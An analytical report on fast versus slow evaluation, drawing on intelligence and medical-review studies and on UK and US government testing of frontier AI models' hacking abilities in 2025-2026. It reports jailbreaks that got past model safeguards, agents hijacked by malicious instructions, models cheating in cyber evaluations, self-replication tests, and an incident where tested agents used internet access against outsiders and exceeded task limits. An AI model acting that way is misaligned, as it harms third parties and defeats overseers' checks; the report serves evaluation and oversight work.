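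Senior analysts, who usually had more than four years in the unit, did somewhat better than junior ones. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, a senior analyst would have assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 per cent of the time, and a junior analyst about 91 per cent. But the study had only 15 people, so a few very good senior analysts could account for much of the gap.

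The analysts' main fault was too much caution. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent, for example from 75 to 90 per cent, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted this adjustment to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones, and they warned other agencies against copying it.

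The researchers first left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, which were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. When they counted these unclear outcomes as partly or half right in a second calculation, the average score worsened only to 0.090. They never scored conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". This is a serious gap for AI evaluators, because many of their most important findings are conditional. They may conclude, for instance, that a model could help with an attack if someone removed its safeguards.

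A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". The researchers translated the words into numbers and again found good accuracy but too much caution. They found no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the accuracy.

It is less clear whether a faster method would have done better than written reports. In a prediction market, people trade on outcomes, and the price, which serves as the forecast, moves with each trade. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared such a market inside the US intelligence agencies with the agencies' reports. Analysts had to read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on that work, objects that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own opinions. It also notes that the analysts' personal forecasts,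 made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market.

Agencies could settle more of these arguments with their own records, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy.

### Quick and full reviews in medicine

Medicine, unlike intelligence analysis, has both quick and slow answers to the same question. In a systematic review, researchers search for every relevant study, check the quality of each and combine the results. This takes 67 weeks on average from registration to publication. A rapid review takes shortcuts, such as searching fewer databases or having one person select the studies instead of two. *Rapid Reviews*, a tutorial for researchers, gives the usual time as a few weeks to six months.

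Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, simulated several shortcuts on 2,512 full reviews published by the international organisation Cochrane. They removed the studies that each shortcut would have missed and recalculated the treatment's effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it.

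| Shortcut | Effect changed by less than 5% | Changed by 5–20% | Changed by 20% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, a large free database | 81% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| Use only the last 20 years of studies | 71% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Leave out trials with fewer than 100 people | 46% | 14% | 15% | 25% |
| Use only the last 5 years of studies | 19% | 12% | 19% | 49% |
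| Use only the largest trial | 34% | 21% | 43% | 2% |

The choice of shortcut matters a great deal. In a survey that Marshall and colleagues cite, 556 guideline writers and policymakers said they would typically tolerate a 10 per cent risk of a wrong answer. Searching only PubMed came close to that level, but using only the last five years of studies left nothing to analyse in about half the reviews.

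The result of the largest trial alone matched the full review on statistical significance, roughly whether the treatment had a detectable effect, in 81 per cent of cases, but the size of the effect was off by 30 per cent or more in a third of them. A quick method can therefore be fairly reliable for judging whether something works but poor for judging how well. Model testing probably has a similar limitation. A few days may be enough to show that a model can complete a hacking task, but not to measure how much it would help a real attacker.

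A less thorough literature search can change a review's estimates without changing its conclusion. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened ways and asked the original reviewers whether their conclusions would change. The most thorough of the shortened searches changed 8 per cent of conclusions and the worst changed 27 per cent, including cases in which the reviewers only became less certain. Only about 2 per cent of conclusions were reversed when the researchers combined one database with another or with a check of reference lists.

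Studies that match real reviews instead of simulating them give broadly similar results:

- Scottish officials assessed 21 medicines and technologies quickly, and NICE, which advises the health service in England, reviewed the same ones in full. According to *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*, their main conclusions were similar in 20 cases. The conclusion was whether to accept or reject, so fairly large differences in the evidence could leave it unchanged.
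- Marshall and colleagues mention a comparison of 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews. Two of the pairs had important differences in their conclusions.
- *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* set nine rapid reviews against three Cochrane reviews. All six on cancer treatments reached the same conclusion as the full review, but only one of the three on a public health topic did.

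Full reviews are an imperfect standard for judging rapid ones. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* repeated ten full reviews. In eight, the new estimate or its margin of uncertainty differed from the original by more than 10 per cent, and five still differed after the researchers corrected discrepancies. Some of the disagreement between rapid and full reviews would probably also appear between two full ones. The studies that rapid methods missed also tended to be of lower quality, so the rapid review may sometimes have been more accurate.

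Rapid assessment of a new AI model is harder than a rapid medical review in two ways. First, medical reviewers save time by leaving out some existing studies, while AI evaluators have to produce the evidence themselves. Second, medical shortcuts shift results in both directions, and Marshall and colleagues found little or no overall bias towards or against treatments. Hurried attempts to elicit an AI model's capabilities mostly underestimate them.

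The mistake is also harder to see in model testing. A reviewer who finds no trials knows the search has failed and can order a fuller one, but an evaluator whose model fails every hacking task may not know whether the model is harmless or whether they stopped testing a dangerous one too early. So the fairly reassuring figures from medicine shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often a two-week model test is wrong.

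### How forecasts of AI have fared

Early forecasters of AI progress mostly underestimated it. Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that performance on a set of mathematics problems reached the upper extreme of what forecasters had thought possible. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

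A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on the first 38 questions to be settled. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across all subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either.

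Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. They expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7. They were a little too high on a software test, predicting 88 per cent when the result was 81, and too low on everyday computer tasks, predicting 60 when the result was 73.

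The forecasters' errors on dangerous abilities are more worrying, because hacking and weapons are the subjects on which governments most want early warning. The median forecast for Cybench, which consists of professional hacking-competition tasks, was 62 per cent, and the actual result was 82 per cent. Forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. That forecast scores 0.98 on the tournament's formula, about twice as bad as a 50 per cent forecast, although one event can't show that 30 per cent was unreasonable. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters had not extended the existing trend on Cybench and had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. On biology, they had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with little expertise.

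By 2026, a forecast could become outdated almost as soon as it was made. Between 20 April and 11 May, a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, using a stricter measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

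A long-range study of AI therefore needs a plan for revising its forecasts, and the Good Judgment results suggest that small, regular revisions would be worth the effort. Such revisions may also be getting easier to make. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models didn't compete against people forecasting at the same time. Good Judgment has an interest in defending its superforecasters' reputation, but the objection is fair. An oversight body could benefit either way, because a model nearly as good as a superforecaster could revise hundreds of routine forecasts every day while staff worked on the few that had changed.

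### Keeping score in an oversight body

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding tournaments on questions that will be settled within six to 24 months and giving more weight to forecasters who do well. This should improve forecasts over that range, but it is doubtful whether it would identify the right people to trust about the more distant future. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no relationship between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

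Evaluators could get feedback much sooner by writing down the score they expect before they test each model. A body that tested five models a month and recorded at least one forecast for each would have 60 or more to check in a year. If the people doing trend research consistently predicted the results better than their colleagues, the director would have some evidence that slow analysis was helping the fast assessments. A surprising result would also be easier to recognise, because nobody could claim afterwards to have expected it.

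This would work for test scores, but not for the judgment a minister most needs, whether the model is dangerous. Suppose evaluators report that a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, and a year later there has been no known attack. The evaluators may have been wrong, the developer may have strengthened the safeguards because of their report, or no criminal may have tried, so the evaluators would have no outcome to put into the Brier formula.

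## The UK AI Security Institute's testing and trend research

Evaluators can test many models on similar tasks and see how the results change, even though they may never learn whether a model they called dangerous would have done real damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this since 2023. It tests new models under deadline and then reuses the results in slower research, which makes it the clearest example of one oversight body doing both kinds of work.

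The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to do both fast assessment and slow analysis from the beginning. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from early 2024, lists evaluating models before and after release as its first function and foundational safety research as its second. AISI started with almost no staff. Its chair recalled in May 2024 that the whole department had employed a single AI researcher in June 2023. The institute had about two dozen researchers by early 2024 and over 30 by that May. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) had 66 contributors, so it has probably grown a good deal since then.

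### Teams for subjects, not speeds

AISI mostly groups its researchers by subject. It has teams for chemistry and biology, for cyber and autonomous systems, and for AI's influence on people. A red team attacks models' safeguards and looks for misbehaviour, and engineers build the testing software.

The CIA did the opposite in 1950, when Smith put daily reporting and long-range estimates in separate offices. At AISI, the cyber team that tests a new model can also be the one that knows how last year's models did, so nobody has to pass that knowledge between offices. But this arrangement doesn't by itself stop a model launch from taking up the whole team's week.

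AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and late October 2026. Only four were mainly about one new model (Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra). The others covered testing methods, safeguards, trends, partnerships and the institute's own security. The posts are only a rough guide to how AISI divides its effort, because they leave out most of its testing. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems and had given very few of them their own post.

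The institute also pays outsiders to do some of the slowest work. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, a grant programme run with several partners, announced 60 research projects and total funding of £27 million. The institute's directors can't reassign university researchers to help with a launch, so grants may protect long research better than any internal rule. But the institute also can't draw on those researchers' expertise at short notice.

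### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, and published its results within about two weeks.

AISI's evaluators first gave Claude Mythos Preview the institute's hidden-flag tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

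Each of those tasks measures one skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

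A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, because ten attempts is a small sample. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos later succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version may well be better, but luck alone could produce a gap of that size. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because an attempt that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 3.

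The score also depends on how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the model is allowed to use. AISI allowed 100 million per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so AISI expected a larger allowance to produce better results. Its score of 22 steps is therefore a minimum, and an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and Mythos Preview wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended networks. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

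Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers it had to get through to reach the equipment, so the failure was not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A hurried evaluator who recorded only "failed the industrial test" would have falsely reassured ministers. The newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

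The April result also changed the institute's longer-term work. AISI expected undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, so it planned harder ones with active monitoring and a simulated response to intruders.

### Five months to build, four days to use

The hardest of the new ranges is called Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and its builders followed many of the security practices that real companies use.

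*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the range. It then tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. It ran two older OpenAI models on the same range for comparison.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
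| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is much firmer evidence than three in ten, since a model with a true success rate below about 74 per cent would be very unlikely to succeed in all twelve. However, all twelve runs were on one network, so they don't measure how often the model would succeed on a different one.

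AISI published the results on 1 December, 18 days after the tests ended and about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. The institute probably spent some of that time checking how the model had succeeded. In July it had reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it could not take a success at face value. In these tests, the evaluators saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behaviour they had not seen in their ranges before.

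In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI warned that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results from GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, no defenders were watching the network. AISI also disclosed a setup error, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as giving the model a head start.

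The setup error weakens the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network from an ordinary starting point, but it affects the comparison between models less. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the newer models are much better at breaking into such networks. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the "Critical" danger level in the company's safety rules. That conclusion seems reasonable, but government should be slower to treat the results as an estimate of how many British companies the model could break into.

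The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which urged organisations to reassess their defences. A company can act on that advice without knowing exactly how much the setup error helped, just as Elazar could have called up reserves without knowing Sadat's intentions.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models now succeed on it every time, so evaluators can no longer use the success rate to compare them. They can still compare time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. But they will need another range soon, and building one costs much more than running the tests. Twelve runs at the median price come to about $2,000, a small sum compared with the cost of five months of specialists' work.

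The results covered only OpenAI's models, although AISI said it expected to test other companies' models too. OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November despite reportedly refusing in September, so the refusal was either partial or short-lived. According to Kelly, Anthropic's refusal was its second within a month. AISI had begun building Zero Energy months earlier, without knowing which models it could test on it.

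### How repeated tests became a trend report

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing mainly on two years of its own test results. Researchers sorted tasks by difficulty or length, usually ran each one ten times per model, and plotted the best result so far against the models' release dates.

Some of the changes were very large:

- In early 2024 the models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning tasks for someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed half.
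- In late 2023 the best models almost never finished software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they finished over 40 per cent.
- Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

The institute also compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. A minister who read only one model's results could have learned that its safeguards were breakable, but not that some developers were making safeguards much harder to break.

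The AI Security Institute used the same kind of comparison to estimate, in July 2026, that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. Researchers looked for the closed model that each open model most resembled. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short cyber tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the ranges. Open models seem to be further behind at long attacks than at single skills.

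AISI's results are hard to compare across years because both its tests and its limits on how long models may work have changed. The institute describes its tests as getting progressively harder to keep up with the models, although Stephenson Harwood praises it for running the same cyber tests since 2023. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each of the easier flag tasks and up to 50 million for the harder ones. It later found that raising these limits changes both the measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Part of any upward trend may therefore come from higher limits, just as some of Iraq's "new" activity in 2002 may have come from more satellite pictures.

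AISI told readers not to treat the Trends Report as a forecast. This was prudent, since the researchers had measured past models and may have underestimated what those models could do. In Sherman Kent's terms, the institute supplied description and reporting but left the hardest part, the estimate, to the reader. A minister deciding what to prepare for in 2027 would have to extrapolate from the charts.

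The institute has also done more forward-looking work. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by AISI's model transparency team (21 May 2026), examines how people oversee AI systems today, whether those methods will still work as models improve, and how they might fail. Testing one new model cannot answer these questions, because a method that works on today's model may fail on next year's. In autumn 2025 the institute interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from doing most mental work. It finished both projects, although they were easy to postpone because neither depended on a developer's release date.

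### From eight months to less than five

The most useful figure in the Trends Report for cyber defence was its estimate that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. The researchers estimated how long a human expert would need for each task, then used METR's method to calculate the time horizon. It rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

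By February 2026, about two months after publication, the estimate was out of date. AISI had by then calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, which it disclosed in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Between February and May it also tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend. AISI didn't know whether they were the start of a new, faster trend.

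The difference matters for planning. Suppose models could complete one-hour tasks in June 2025. If the doubling time were eight months, they would reach eight-hour tasks by June 2027. If it were 4.7 months, they would reach 34-hour tasks, or most of a working week. A security official who had prepared for the slower rate would then have underestimated what attackers could do with these models.

By calling eight months an "upper bound", AISI had warned that progress might be faster. The two estimates probably also cover different periods. If progress sped up in late 2024, an estimate that includes 2023 will show slower progress than one that doesn't, even if both use the same data. But few officials will remember the words "upper bound" after reading that performance doubles every eight months, and the Trends Report's summary omitted them.

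The delay before publication also made the faster estimate less useful. The researchers had it in February, but the public didn't get it until May, after the models had already exceeded it. AISI could have published a short correction in February. It may have wanted more data first, understandably, since the new estimate differed so much from one published two months before. The forecasting tournament measured this same choice between small, early revisions and large, late ones. An institute that updated its chart every month would not have to treat each change as an announcement.

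The May study had limits that more frequent updates wouldn't remove. According to Help Net Security, AISI said its evidence could not show how the rate would change, when models would reach particular abilities, or how they would perform against defended company systems. Seven months later, Zero Energy partly answered the last question with a new kind of test rather than a longer trend line.

### The pause after the July incident

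On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Some of the AI agents under test had used their internet access against outsiders without permission. In its *Incident Report* of 4 August, AISI said that this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a single task and that staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it. AISI later said that the incident caused no real-world harm.

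The institute had studied related dangers earlier in the year. In March it published a test of whether agents can break out of a closed environment. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own closed environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. But the evaluators deliberately gave the July agents the internet access that a real attacker would have, so those agents didn't need to break out.

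AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before restarting them, it promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and reconsider how it designed the tests. Several teams worked on these changes with help from the NCSC. On 1 October 2026, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing.

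The pause lasted about two months, and the September launches went ahead, beginning with GPT-6 Astra. The institute could still do safer work, and on 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But it didn't publish the model's results on the Zero Energy range until December, almost three months after the launch. The pause may explain some of that delay, although the range might not have been ready any sooner.

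Other work seems to have slowed too. AISI published at least six blog posts in July and two between the incident report and the announcement of 1 October. This is weak evidence of how much research the emergency displaced, because August is quiet in most government offices and posts often describe work that researchers finished weeks earlier. But it fits the institute's statement that several teams were committed to the repairs.

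A quota for long-range research would not have prevented this crowding out, because nobody at AISI could responsibly have told the security staff to wait for a trend study to be finished. A body that plans to use all of its researchers' time has nobody free when such an emergency comes, and it will lose assessments, research or both. AISI at least paused only its riskiest tests.

The institute also used the incident for longer work. On 12 October it published guidance on the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. On 23 October, almost three months after the incident, AISI (2026) published a study of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had gone beyond what its task allowed. Anthropic carried out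 a separate analysis.

The August report appeared within a week and covered what happened and what the institute would do next. Another laboratory could use it straight away to check its own internet controls, rather than waiting another eleven weeks for the October study. The October study examined whether the model itself had failed to respect limits, which matters to any company that wants to let such a model work unsupervised for hours.

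## US government assessments of new models in 2025 and 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK institute's American counterpart, sped up more abruptly. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 253 days after the release of R1, the DeepSeek model that had set off a fall in stock prices. In July 2026 it published results on Kimi K3 seven days after that model's release. By then the US government had also begun holding back American models while its testers examined them, so slow testing could delay a model's launch as well as the report on it.

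### The wait after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it, it did about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several benchmarks, and it seemed to have cost very little to train. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company, because investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry the same day, when neither he nor investors had a CAISI evaluation of the model.

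When CAISI published one on 30 September, it compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The testers used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built with universities and federal agencies. Their main findings were unfavourable to DeepSeek:

- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.
- One American model performed at a similar level to V3.1 for 35 per cent less money.
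- AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, some of them sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.
- With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 per cent.

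CAISI tested DeepSeek's V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 within two months of their release in August 2025, so it does not need eight months to test a model. The administration had instructed it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and much of the delay came before that instruction. The intelligence agencies similarly lost the summer of 2002 because nobody relayed a request for an Iraq estimate.

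Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and the evaluation's release in September, so many developers had chosen a model before they could read CAISI's warning about hijacked agents. The evaluation also doesn't show whether investors were right about R1's price in January, because none of the four American models it included were on the market then.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test scores support the first claim fairly well, but the second goes further than the evidence, since CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models.

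### Seven days for Kimi K3

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The Miami Herald reported in May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI had also signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

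UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They ran two tests, both on hacking. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The other test was The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network. The testers said they ran so few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they didn't cover biology or chemistry.

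| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is less certain, because eight percentage points equal the credit for only about three tasks, though Kimi K3 also did better on the network test. Kimi K3 made only ten attempts at the whole network, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

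The testers also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of American and Chinese models over time. They used a method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, which puts all the models on one scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance.

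In this way, a week of testing can add to a record going back years. But Kimi K3's position came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions came from many tasks in several areas of hacking, so the testers gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. Even that margin probably can't account for how the model would perform at kinds of hacking they didn't test.

An official who read only the opening lines would have learned that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best models. I think the one run it completed, which the testers reported much further down, was more important. From that run, they concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone had given it access. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the same test in April, and Anthropic had released it only to selected customers. If Moonshot kept to its schedule,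 Kimi K3, which could sometimes do the same, was free to download 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was less capable, averaging 17 steps to Mythos Preview's 22, but defenders had little time to prepare.

Neither government could make Moonshot keep its weights private, so the assessment mainly helped people judge how urgently to prepare. The AI Security Institute planned to run its broader set of hacking tests once the weights were released. The two bodies still called the results preliminary when they updated their joint page on 12 August.

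### Two American companies in June

The government could try to change when American developers released their models. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give agencies access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had said 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability. It also told them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Two cases arose before the 60 days ended.

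Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

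At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on PBS that the Amazon finding had alarmed the White House, which then acted very quickly.

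This was a binding order under export control law. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) identifies the document as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a specific export, but Anthropic's own account doesn't include that detail. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

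Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science and technology, asked it to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials responded. The company called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just watched Commerce force a competitor's best models offline and can't have felt entirely free to refuse.

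| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of restriction | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June |
| Form | Export control order | Export control order | Request |
| Users during it | None | None until 26 June, then over 100 US organisations | About 20 partners |
| End | Back on general sale 1 July | Still limited to some US organisations on 9 July | General release 9 July |
| Length | 19 days | 14 days before the first users returned | 13 days |

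### What the testing changed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company spent the interval reviewing Amazon's evidence with the government and training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes Fable 5 somewhat worse for legitimate users.

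It is less clear that the fix removed much danger. Anthropic gave the same problems to older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but *Intel agencies*, from the specialist cybersecurity outlet CyberScoop, also reports that older commercial models and Chinese open models could already do what Amazon had described.

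A baseline comparison like this is one of the quickest parts of an evaluation. Anthropic had already checked the findings against other public models when it published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on 12 June, the day the order arrived. Officials could have learned whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new by asking CAISI to run the comparison before they issued the order. The order gave no details of the security concern, so they may have done this, or they may have known about something worse.

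Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government shut the model off.

OpenAI's case left even less of a public record. CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said federal reviewers had raised concerns for the company to resolve but did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 13 days made GPT-5.6 safer.

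Two later results suggest that the June model was well short of the most serious level of danger. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. Sol also failed every run on the UK institute's Zero Energy network in November. Neither result shows how easily someone could have used the model for smaller attacks.

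### Should a launch wait for a test?

The main reason to test before release is that a developer can switch off a closed model but can't retrieve attack code the model has already written for someone. The administration reportedly hoped that a staggered launch would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

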